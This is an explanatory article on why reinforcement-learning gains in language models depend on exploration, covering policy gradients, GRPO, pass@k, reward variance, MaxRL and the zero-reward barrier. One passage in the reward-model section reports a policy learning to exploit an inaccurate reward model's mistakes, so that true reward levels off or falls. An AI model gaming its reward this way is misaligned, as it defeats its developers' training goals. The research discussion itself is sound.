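# Exploration and marginal reinforcement: why capability gains in reinforcement learning depend on finding better behaviour

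## Reinforcement learning and the argument about exploration

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts. A game-playing program might be scored on the points it collects, a robot arm on whether it opens a drawer, and a language model on whether its answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer. Training then makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Supervised learning, the more familiar method, uses examples of correct output prepared in advance. Reinforcement learning does not need these examples, but the system has to produce good behaviour itself before anyone can score it. How much training can improve the system therefore depends on what the system tries.

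Developers now use reinforcement learning late in building language models, after pretraining on large amounts of text. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) date the method's first large-scale use on language models to InstructGPT, a 2022 system. The *starting model* is the pretrained model that reinforcement learning starts from; many papers call it the base model.

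### The working parts

Suppose a model has to find how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Their sum counts the 6 multiples of 15 twice, so the answer is 47. A model that doesn't subtract the overlap will answer 53. A short program compares the model's final answer with 47 and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each *action* in each situation. Here the policy is the language model. The situation, or *state*, is the problem plus whatever the model has written so far, and an action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Appending the token gives the next state, so only the model's choice of tokens is random. With a robot, the same motor command can also have different results. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from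 the first token to the final answer. The *reward* is the checker's 1 or 0, and it is called an *outcome reward* because it depends only on the final result.

The *return* from time t is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that practitioners set it to 1 for language models. If the only reward comes at the end of a rollout, every token then has the same return, including the tokens of a pointless detour on the way to 47.

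The *advantage* is how much better an action or rollout scored than the policy's average in the same situation. If the model reaches the correct answer, 47, in a quarter of its attempts, its average score is 0.25. A correct rollout then has an advantage of +0.75, and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If the model already succeeds nine times in ten, a correct rollout has an advantage of only +0.1.

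The *exploration policy* is the policy that generates the rollouts used for training. Training is *on-policy* when the current policy generates its own rollouts and *off-policy* when they come from somewhere else, such as an older version of the model or a stronger model's solutions. Yang and colleagues find that reinforcement learning on language models is almost entirely on-policy. The exploration policy is therefore usually the model being trained, sampled with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks tokens other than the most likely one.

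### The policy-gradient update

Write θ for the network's parameters and π_θ(a | s) for the probability it gives to action a in state s. The basic update for one sampled action is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The update moves the parameters in the direction that makes the sampled action more likely, by an amount proportional to the advantage A_t. A negative advantage reverses the direction. The learning rate α is a small positive number that sets the step size.

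The logarithm comes from the derivation, and the derivation matters for the argument about exploration. The aim is to raise the average return J(θ), which is a sum over every possible rollout of its probability times its return. Nobody can compute that sum for a language model. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and this identity turns the slope of J into an average over rollouts drawn from the policy itself:

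$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big( \sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big)$$

A handful of sampled rollouts τ now gives a usable estimate, but a rollout that isn't sampled adds nothing to it, however well it would have scored. Subtracting the average from the return makes A_t an advantage. This leaves the estimate's expected direction unchanged and removes much of the noise.

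Practical algorithms also limit how much each update can change the policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) calculates the ratio of each action's current probability to its probability when the rollout was collected, and stops adjusting the probability once this ratio has moved beyond a set margin in the desired direction. With a margin of 20%, an action that starts at a probability of 0.01 stops gaining at about 0.012 until the next batch of rollouts. At that rate, it needs about 22 batches to reach 0.5.

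### Scoring a group against its own mean

PPO estimates the policy's average with a second neural network, often as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same problem G times, and the group's own mean serves as the average. If r_i is the reward of rollout i,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

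where std is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every token in rollout i receives the same advantage A_i, and the rest of the update follows PPO, with an added penalty for drifting from a reference model. DeepSeek used 64 rollouts per question. Eight are enough to show the behaviour on the counting problem:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout | The same two without dividing by std |
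|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none sampled | 0 | none; 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875; −0.125 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.5; −0.5 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125; −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | none sampled | 0; none |

When all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, nothing differs from the mean and the advantages vanish. *RePO* (2025), a proposal for reusing older rollouts, notes that this happens on tasks that are very easy or very hard for the current model. (How much the rewards differ within a group, the reward variance, turns out to matter well beyond these two extremes.)

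The last column shows a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. Lambert says that this division gives extra weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves, and that removing it corrects the bias but shrinks the signal from a single success on a hard problem.

### Counting success over several attempts

A model's accuracy on one attempt hides how often it would succeed if allowed more. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

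$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

In practice p is unknown. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, collected n attempts at each problem, counted the c correct ones and asked how often k attempts picked from those n would include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Chen and colleagues then averaged over problems. Suppose the model makes ten attempts at the counting problem and gets two right. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain no correct one, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, about 78%. The simpler formula uses the observed success rate of 0.2 and gives 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5, about 67%, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. Their formula needs independent attempts and an n that is large relative to k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) restates these conditions because some evaluations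 of coding systems don't meet them.

A model can solve far more problems with many attempts than with one. Chen and colleagues tested Codex, a language model they had trained further on public code, on 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. On one example problem, a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.005, so the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts (pass@100) was about 39%.

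Pass@k can also mislead when k is large, because a model can reach the right answer by guessing. On the counting problem, a model that guessed a random whole number from 1 to 100 would reach a pass@256 of 92%. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore proposes checking the reasoning in a sample of the successful attempts.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

*Exploring* means producing varied behaviour during training, which can lower performance while it lasts. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so the sampling that scores best on average differs from the sampling that finds rare solutions.

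*Improving average performance* means raising pass@1, which can happen in very different ways. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose accuracy rises from 30% to 60%. The model may have gone from solving each of ten problems 30% of the time to solving each 60% of the time. Or it may have gone from always solving three of the problems and never the other seven to always solving six and never the other four. Pass@1 is the same in both cases, but pass@64 stays near 100% in the first and doubles from 30% to 60% in the second.

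Only the model that went from three solvable problems to six *gained a new capability*. Training made the other model more reliable on ten problems it could already solve, which is called *elicitation*.

"Could already solve" is hard to define. Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this is too generous. As Li and Liu (2026) explain in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, a language model's output layer gives some probability above zero to a vast range of token sequences, including correct solutions it would not produce in any practical amount of sampling. Almost nothing would then count as new. Li and Liu instead consider what the model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. Zhai and colleagues in effect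 do the same when they measure, since they stop at 64 attempts. This definition is more useful, though what counts as new then depends on the chosen budget.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument that capability gains depend on exploration runs as follows.

1. An update strengthens behaviour that the exploration policy sampled, and whatever shares parameters with that behaviour.
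2. It does so in proportion to how far the behaviour beat the current average.
3. Large gains are therefore built from successive small ones.
4. So training gets only as far as the exploration policy keeps producing something better.

The first half of premise 1 follows directly from the update formula, and nobody seriously contests it. The qualification about shared parameters is harder to make precise. One network handles every problem, so a model that learns to subtract the overlap on the counting problem may start doing so on a probability question it has never answered correctly. Lowering the probability of the wrong answer 53 also makes other answers more likely, some of which the model has not yet tried. How far these effects extend is an empirical question, and the further they extend, the weaker the limit in premise 4 becomes.

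Premise 2 is exact for the plain policy gradient and approximate for the methods in common use. GRPO's division by the standard deviation rescales the advantages differently for each problem, and PPO's clipping limits them, but neither changes the direction of the push. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* describes a drawback of this. PPO pushes down any action that is not known to beat the current average, including an unfamiliar action that would beat it only after some practice. In the post's example, a system would receive a reward of 2 for one particular sentence about a party, but it may never learn to produce that sentence because training penalises its earlier attempts.

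Premise 3 is more disputed, partly because "small" can describe either changes in probability or improvements in the solutions themselves. Changes in probability are small by design, as the PPO arithmetic above shows, but the solutions need not improve gradually. The checker gives no partial credit, and a model that produces the correct method once by chance can have that method reinforced directly, without passing through a series of slightly better methods. Li and Liu show how abrupt the result can be when training includes a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the starting model. The ideal end point multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(R/β), where R is its reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a correct answer starts at 0.1% and earns a reward of 1, against 0 for everything else. With β at 0.2 it ends at 13%, and with β at 0.1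 it ends at 96%. A defender of the premise can reply that this end point assumes a score for every possible answer, whereas real training scores only the answers the model produces.

Premise 4 is the conclusion and the most disputed part of the argument. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (Jiang, Marangola and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training robot policies, states almost word for word that a policy can surpass its current behaviour only by producing rollouts that differ from the ones it already favours, so that training can reinforce the better ones. Qu's experiments on three small language models also support the premise. Some versions of the models could reliably carry out every component skill of a task but still failed to improve, because no complete solution appeared among the training samples. After a modest amount of supervised practice at combining the skills, the models produced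 complete solutions at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning then produced substantial gains.

Critics question how tightly exploration limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Off-policy training can bring in solutions that the model would never have sampled, so the limit is set by the exploration policy, not the model. Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning as practised gives language models new capabilities or mostly elicits old ones. The limit also loosens as the number of rollouts grows. A solution with a probability of one in 10,000 per rollout has less than a 1% chance of appearing in 80 rollouts but is almost certain to appear in 100,000.

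## How training strengthens behaviour that is slightly better than average

Under premise 2 of the argument, each update is proportional to the advantage. How quickly a small advantage changes what a policy usually does also depends on how common the better behaviour already is. This dependence differs so much between two standard update rules that one can take more than 30,000 times as long as the other to change the policy's usual behaviour.

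### Two rules for raising a probability

Take one situation in which the policy chooses among a few behaviours. Behaviour i has probability p_i and reward r_i, and the average reward r̄ is the sum of all the p_i r_i. The *multiplicative update* multiplies each probability by an exponential in the reward and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$p_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{p_i \exp(\eta\, r_i)}{\sum_j p_j \exp(\eta\, r_j)}$$

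Here η is the step size. Li and Liu's end point for penalised training has the same form with η = 1/β, so it is equivalent to one large step of this rule.

When η is small, exp(η r_i) is close to 1 + η r_i and the denominator is close to 1 + η r̄. If time t counts the step size multiplied by the number of steps, each probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

The term in brackets is the advantage. A behaviour with an advantage of 0.1 grows by about 10% per unit of time, whether it starts at one in ten or one in a billion. The average reward then changes at the rate

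$$\frac{d\bar r}{dt} = \sum_i r_i\, p_i\,(r_i - \bar r) = \sum_i p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(r)$$

The second equality holds because the terms p_i (r_i − r̄) sum to zero, so subtracting r̄ from the first r_i doesn't change the total. The average reward therefore rises at a rate equal to the *reward variance*, which measures how much reward differs between the rollouts a policy is likely to produce on one task. Learning stops if every likely rollout gets the same reward, even if that reward is low.

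Neural networks usually follow a different rule. A network gives each behaviour a score θ_i and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes p_i proportional to exp(θ_i). The slope of the average reward with respect to θ_i is p_i A_i, the probability times the advantage. If training follows that slope, the average reward rises at the rate

$$\frac{d\bar r}{dt} = \sum_i (p_i A_i)^2$$

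The extra factor of p_i, which the multiplicative update lacks, arises because training pushes on a behaviour only when the policy samples it. A behaviour that appears once in a million rollouts therefore gets pushed only once in a million rollouts.

The two updates differ most when success is rare. Suppose one behaviour earns 1, the only alternative earns 0, and p is the success rate. Under the multiplicative update, p grows at the rate p(1 − p), and rising from one in a million to one half takes ln(999,999), or about 14 units of time. Under the plain softmax gradient, p grows at the rate 2p²(1 − p)², and the same increase takes about 500,000 units. Half of that time is spent rising from one in a million to two in a million.

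A larger learning rate would shorten both times, but the same learning rate applies to every problem in the training set. A problem that starts at a 10% success rate needs only about 7 units under the plain gradient, so a learning rate large enough for the one-in-a-million problem would wreck the policy on the easier problem.

### A worked example with a hidden best behaviour

Now take three behaviours. A earns 0.50 and has a probability of about 0.9. B earns 0.55 and has a probability of about 0.1. C earns 1.0 but has a probability of one in a billion. The exact multiplicative update with step size 1 gives:

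| Step | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.0000001% | 0.505 |
| 20 | 77% | 23% | 0.002% | 0.512 |
| 30 | 67% | 33% | 0.24% | 0.518 |
| 41 | 36% | 31% | 32% | 0.677 |
| 50 | 1% | 2% | 97% | 0.987 |

The average barely moves for thirty steps, and nearly all of the visible gain comes from B replacing A. Meanwhile, C doubles every step and a half. It catches up after about 41 steps and takes over within a few more.

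This calculation uses the reward of every behaviour, including C, whereas a learner that has to sample uses only the rewards of the behaviours it draws. With 16 samples a step, it makes 656 draws in 41 steps, and at C's starting probability the chance that any of them is C is below one in a million. Its updates therefore act only on A and B. On average, B overtakes A after about 44 steps, and the reward rises to 0.55 and stays there, so the training curve looks like that of a healthy run that has converged.

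GRPO's division by the standard deviation speeds up the climb to 0.55 but has no effect on C. When B makes up a tenth of the samples, its reward is only 0.045 above the average. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.015 raises this advantage to +3, the same as if B had passed and the other samples had failed.

Part of the problem would remain even if the learner could compute the exact softmax gradient, with C included, instead of estimating it from samples. C's advantage is eleven times B's, but its probability is so small that the first update to its score would be about nine million times smaller than the update to B's.

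### When the likely answers all score about the same

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that this weakness carries over to real language models. Write V(x) for the model's average reward on a prompt x. The size of its gradient obeys

$$\lVert \nabla V(x) \rVert \le 6\, L\, \gamma(x)\, \mathrm{STD}(r)^{2/3}$$

where L is the output length, γ(x) bounds how strongly the network's scores respond to its parameters, and STD(r) is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own outputs, the square root of the reward variance. The average reward doesn't appear on the right-hand side. A model that scores 0.1 every time gets as little gradient as one that scores 1.0 every time. PPO inherits the problem, because its gradient matches the plain one at the start of each round of updates.

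Razin and colleagues also bounded the training time for a simplified linear model. Reinforcement learning needs time at least on the order of 1/STD² to learn the correct label, where STD is the standard deviation of the reward, while supervised training on that label needs only about ln(1/STD). At a success rate of one in a million, these are roughly 1,000,000 and 7, ignoring constants.

The experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, which were small models even then, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many prompts had a low average reward with almost no spread, often because the model continued the input text instead of doing the task. On NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, the correlation between a prompt's initial spread in reward and how much training changed its average reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised training.

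Poor exploration could have produced the same pattern, but a second set of experiments ruled it out. These used classification tasks with so few possible labels that the exact gradient over all of them could be computed. Some training examples were given a correct label that pretraining had made improbable. Reinforcement learning still failed to learn these examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training learned them quickly. This counts against a simple reading of premise 4. The exact gradient took the correct label into account, yet reinforcement learning made almost no progress because that label was too improbable at the start.

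On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached a training reward of 0.101. Raising the learning rate, raising the temperature or adding a bonus for randomness lowered the reward to between 0.011 and 0.080. A round of supervised training before reinforcement learning raised it to 0.537. With a shorter supervised phase, using 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual steps, reinforcement learning still reached 96% of the reward that followed the full phase.

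### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

Many tasks have no answer checker. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward. They usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy alone does not make a reward model effective for training.

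Their first theorem gives a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound scales as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises it tenfold. The proof shows that low variance shrinks the higher derivatives as well as the initial gradient, which prevents the gradient from growing quickly once training starts. The actual slowdown can be much larger than the bound implies. In the two-behaviour case above, a thousandfold drop in variance makes training about a thousand times slower.

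Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on the distances between them. A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still give almost identical scores to all the answers that the policy is likely to produce. Stretching the whole scale does not fix this if most of the range covers answers that the policy never gives. The second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which the policy improves arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which it improves much faster because that model happens to single out a good answer. A third theorem shows that the best reward model for one policy can be a poor one for another, because the two policies produce different answers.

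The second and third theorems assume a separate parameter for every possible output, and all three assume exact gradients, so experiments are needed to test whether the results hold without these assumptions. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using six reward models whose scores were put on a common scale. Scores from another reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward, in place of actual human preferences. Five of the six reward models had learned from preference data. The sixth compressed the ArmoRM scores into a narrower range without changing their order.

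| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Learned only from other models' answers | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, even training on the unsqueezed true reward did worse than training on one of the learned substitutes. Across all the reward models, variance correlated at 0.982 with the first-pass gain in the reward used for training, and at 0.834 with the gain in true reward. A combination of variance and accuracy predicted the gain in true reward best, at 0.940. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from only a handful of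 reward models, one of which was designed to demonstrate the effect.

The reward model's accuracy still matters. When training ran longer on an inaccurate reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, because the policy learned to exploit the model's mistakes. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but these gains did not carry over to the true reward.

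Reward variance is different from the variance of gradient estimates, which is noise that researchers usually want to reduce. That noise may not be the main obstacle to policy optimisation. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018) traced much of the difficulty to the shape of the objective itself. More precise gradient estimates do not make flat regions of the objective any steeper.

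In theory, natural policy gradient fixes the flatness by correcting each step for how sensitive the probabilities are to the parameters. When every behaviour has its own score, this reproduces the multiplicative update. But the method requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for each parameter, which Razin and colleagues call impractical for large language models.

### How much one pass or fail can teach

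The same limit shows up in the amount of information that a checker returns. One bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. A pass-or-fail result with success rate p carries on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, and a learner can't extract more than that from it. The table gives this ceiling for four success rates, with the reward variance p(1 − p) and the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains both a pass and a fail, without which GRPO learns nothing from the group.

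| Success rate | Bits per rollout, at most | Reward variance | Chance of a mixed group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.00002 | 0.000001 | 0.0008% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.0099 | 8% |
| 1 in 8 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 66% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 99% |

At a success rate of one in a million, a learner needs about 47,000 rollouts on average to collect one bit of information. At a 1% success rate, a pass carries 6.6 bits and a fail only 0.014, but 99 rollouts in 100 are fails. A worked solution gives the learner the equivalent of a pass every time, which helps to explain why a little supervised training helped so much on NarrativeQA.

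Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed this limit in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* by comparing four measures of the signal in a group of rollouts: the entropy H(p), the chance that the group contains both successes and failures, the sum of the squared advantages, and the number of success-failure pairs. All four peak when the success rate p is 50%. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) uses the reward variance p(1 − p), which also peaks at 50%, to decide how many rollouts each problem should get.

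To test the idea, Zhu and colleagues steered groups of rollouts towards a 50% success rate. When only one or two of eight rollouts succeeded, the model continued from the replayed beginning of a successful one. When six or seven succeeded, it continued from the beginning of a failed one, to make the task harder. The model was trained only on the new continuation, with the replayed text serving as context. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software-repair tasks, a 14-billion-parameter model reached the ordinary method's best score 2.01 times as fast, and a 32-billion-parameter model did so 1.55 times as fast. Some of the saving came from not having to generate the replayed text. The gain was mostly in speed, since the smaller model's peak score rose only from 27.4% to 29.5%.

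One of their ablations is more telling than the headline figures. On mathematics problems with a 4-billion-parameter model, head starts alone gave a speedup of 1.13, and adding the handicaps on easy problems raised it to 1.92. Helping the model with hard problems can't explain that difference, whereas restoring contrast to one-sided groups can. (The scores average eight evaluations of each checkpoint, not eight separate training runs, so they say little about luck in training.)

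Zhu and colleagues describe 50% as a target for the reward signal, not a rule about which problems to train on. One bit of information from a problem the model already solves half the time may be worth much less than one bit from a new problem. Their method discards groups in which all eight rollouts fail, so the model must find its first success on its own.

### Better behaviour that turns up and isn't learned

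Premise 4 leaves open whether training learns whatever exploration produces. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this by logging every attempt made during training and comparing the scores of the best attempts with the learned policy's average score. A small gap would mean that the learner had made full use of what it found and needed better exploration, while a large gap would mean that it had found good behaviour but failed to keep it.

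Berseth used two common algorithms, PPO and the Deep Q-Network (DQN), on tasks that were mostly video games and simulated robots. DQN estimates the value of each action, usually picks the highest, and stores past experience for reuse. The best experience was typically two to three times as good as the learned policy. On five Atari games chosen to represent the whole collection, both algorithms achieved only a little over 30% of their best experience, measured from their starting performance. The gap did not close with more training. There was hardly any gap on HalfCheetah, an easy running task. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for difficult exploration, the learned policy scored close to zero even though training had produced many good attempts.

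To improve exploration, Berseth added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Scores improved, but the best experience improved faster than the policy did, so the gap between them widened. Replacing a three-layer network with an 18-layer one on Atari games also widened the gap, as did adding layers on HalfCheetah.

Some of the gap could be luck. For most tasks, "best experience" means the top 5% of attempts, which will beat the average for any policy with variable results. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of half the mean, the top 5% would average about twice the mean even with nothing left to learn. To address this, Berseth used deterministic versions of the games, where replaying the same actions always gives the same score. The best attempt could therefore always be repeated, but the learned policy still scored well below it.

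This answer is good but incomplete. DQN deliberately takes some random actions during training, and in a simplified version of Breakout a good part of the gap disappeared once Berseth switched them off. In such cases the policy had learned more than its training score showed. Repeating one fixed sequence of actions is also easier than learning a policy that works in varied situations. So the 30% figure probably overstates the failure to learn, though the Montezuma result is hard to attribute to luck. Berseth's agents were also small networks trained from scratch, and pretrained language models may retain more of the good behaviour they find.

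### Credit for the wrong steps

A model can fail to learn from a good rollout because the training signal doesn't identify which part was good. An outcome reward gives every token the same credit and, as *Know What You Know* (2026) notes, never directly scores the intermediate reasoning.

The correct sum in the counting problem is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. A model that wrongly counts 34 multiples of 3 and 7 multiples of 15 also gets 47, so training strengthens both mistakes. Another model might make its only mistake in the final subtraction, and training then weakens all of its correct steps.

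These errors cancel over enough rollouts, because a useful step appears in a larger share of successes than of failures, but the number needed can be large. Suppose the model checks for overlap in a quarter of its attempts, and that it succeeds 40% of the time with the check and 20% without it. Its overall success rate is 25%, so a rollout with the check has an advantage of +0.75 if it passes and −0.25 if it fails, which averages +0.15. Although the check doubles the success rate, 60% of the rollouts that include it fail, and training on those makes the check less likely. It takes about 43 rollouts with the check, or about 170 in total, for the average benefit to be two standard errors above zero, so an estimate from a group of 16 will often have the wrong sign.

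More rollouts don't help when a faulty method reliably gets the right answer. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes between the checker accepting the final answer and every step being valid. A reward of 1 guarantees only the first. Under the multiplicative update, the probabilities of sound and faulty solutions that earn 1 grow by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. If a fifth of the model's correct answers rest on faulty reasoning when its success rate is 25%, a fifth still do at 95%, and these answers have grown from 5% to 19% of all attempts. The plain softmax gradient is worse in one respect, because it favours whichever kind of solution was more common to begin with. The usual proposal is to reward intermediate steps, but that creates other problems.

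### Giving rare successes more weight

The slow start under the plain gradient comes partly from the choice of objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the success rate p. Supervised training maximises log p, whose gradient is the gradient of p divided by p, so a problem with a success rate of 1% gets a hundred times the weight. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced a method, MaxRL, that moves the first objective towards the second. It starts from the series

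$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}, \qquad \nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla\, \text{pass@}k$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, pass@1, while MaxRL keeps the first T terms, where T rises with the number of rollouts. This takes a one-line code change, to average over the K successful rollouts instead of all N. If one rollout in eight succeeds, MaxRL gives the success an advantage of +7 and each failure −1, compared with +2.65 and −0.38 under GRPO.

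Every method here multiplies the gradient of p by a weight w(p), so for each one we can repeat the earlier calculation of p rising from one in a million to one half. The last column assumes 16 rollouts per step and uses the average update.

| Objective | Weight with unlimited rollouts | Time with unlimited rollouts | Time with 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
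| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 1,000 | 130,000 |
| Maximum likelihood, approached by MaxRL | 1/p | 7 | 33,000 |

The benefit is far smaller with a realistic number of rollouts. With 16, a lone success can get at most about 15 times the ordinary weight, whereas the full maximum-likelihood weight would be a million times the ordinary one. *SERA* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this shortfall, which depends on both the success rate and the number of rollouts. At a 1% success rate, 16 rollouts give about 15% of the full weight, and at 50% they give practically all of it. SERA moves rollouts from easier problems to harder ones to make this share more even. On mazes and mathematics, it solved more problems over repeated attempts than MaxRL did with the same total number of rollouts.

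*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* tested MaxRL on four kinds of task. In image classification, where exact maximum likelihood is available for comparison, MaxRL with enough rollouts closely followed the exact method, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no real progress from its low starting success rate. On a million computer-generated mazes, MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze beat an ordinary policy-gradient method with 128, and with 16 it beat GRPO with 128. On a fixed set of school mathematics problems, MaxRL was slower at first, but the other methods peaked after about 10 passes through the data and MaxRL overtook them at around 30. With two Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks and needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts to reach the same chance of at least one correct answer.

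MaxRL's emphasis on hard problems is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' preference for a 50% success rate. A 50% success rate gives the most contrast per rollout, while MaxRL changes the size of the training step once a contrast has appeared. Larger steps are risky because every token of the lone success gets an advantage of +7. If that rollout reached the answer through a faulty step or a lucky guess, training strengthens that step or guess as much as the rest of the rollout.

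So far, MaxRL works only with pass-or-fail rewards. Premise 4 also still holds for it, because it averages over successful rollouts and makes no update when there are none. With a success rate of one in a million and 16 rollouts per step, only about one step in 62,500 produces an update.

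## What happens when the better behaviour is never tried

When all of a learner's rollouts fail, it has hit the *zero-reward barrier*. Outcome rewards give it no direction for improvement, whether it uses MaxRL or GRPO, so the policy doesn't change until a rollout succeeds by luck. On a task with many steps, that can take impractically long.

### A chain that random behaviour almost never crosses

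A standard example comes from Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). There are n states in a row. The learner starts at the left end, and the only reward is at the right end. In each state, two of the three actions move the learner one step left and the third moves it one step right. At the left end, a left move leaves the learner where it is.

Suppose the policy picks actions at random, and let e_i be the average number of steps it needs to get from state i to state i + 1. From the first state this takes 3 steps, because one action in three works. From a later state, a wrong move costs one step, then e_{i−1} steps to get back, and then e_i steps to try again:

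$$e_i = 1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\,(e_{i-1} + e_i), \qquad \text{so} \qquad e_i = 3 + 2e_{i-1} = 3(2^i - 1)$$

Each advance takes more than twice as long as the one before. Adding up the times for the n − 1 advances gives Kakade and Langford's total of 3(2^n − n − 1).

| States | Average steps for the random policy | Steps if it always goes right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78 | 4 |
| 10 | 3,039 | 9 |
| 20 | 3,145,665 | 19 |
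| 50 | about 3.4 × 10^15 | 49 |

At a million steps per second, an agent would take about 107 years to reach the rewarding state in the 50-state chain. Until then every reward is zero, so any sensible estimate of the gradient is also zero. Kakade and Langford conclude that every on-policy method must run at least this long before it can improve.

Good policies are not especially different from the random one. A policy that went right 60% of the time, instead of 33%, would cross the 50-state chain in about 235 steps. But before the first success, the rewards don't indicate that the agent should go right.

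Another policy's rollouts could reach the goal, but the policy gradient is an average over the current policy's own rollouts. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each borrowed rollout by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. A policy that always goes right takes the direct path every time, whereas the random policy takes it with probability 3^−49, so the two probabilities differ by a factor of about 10^23. Kakade and Langford reject importance sampling here because such factors grow exponentially with the length of the chain. (Training on the borrowed success without the correction can work, but that is close to supervised learning from an example.)

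Their own remedy is a *restart distribution*, which starts rollouts from states spread along the chain. A learner that starts next to the goal reaches it on its first move a third of the time. The method requires an environment that can be reset to a chosen state, which is usually possible in a simulator but often not in the physical world.

### Learning that makes useful visits rarer

The chain is hard to explore from the start, but a policy can also begin with reasonable exploration and lose it through training. Kakade and Langford's second example has only two states, i and j. Suppose staying in i earns a reward of 1 per step, staying in j earns 2, and moving between them earns nothing. The best policy goes to j and stays there.

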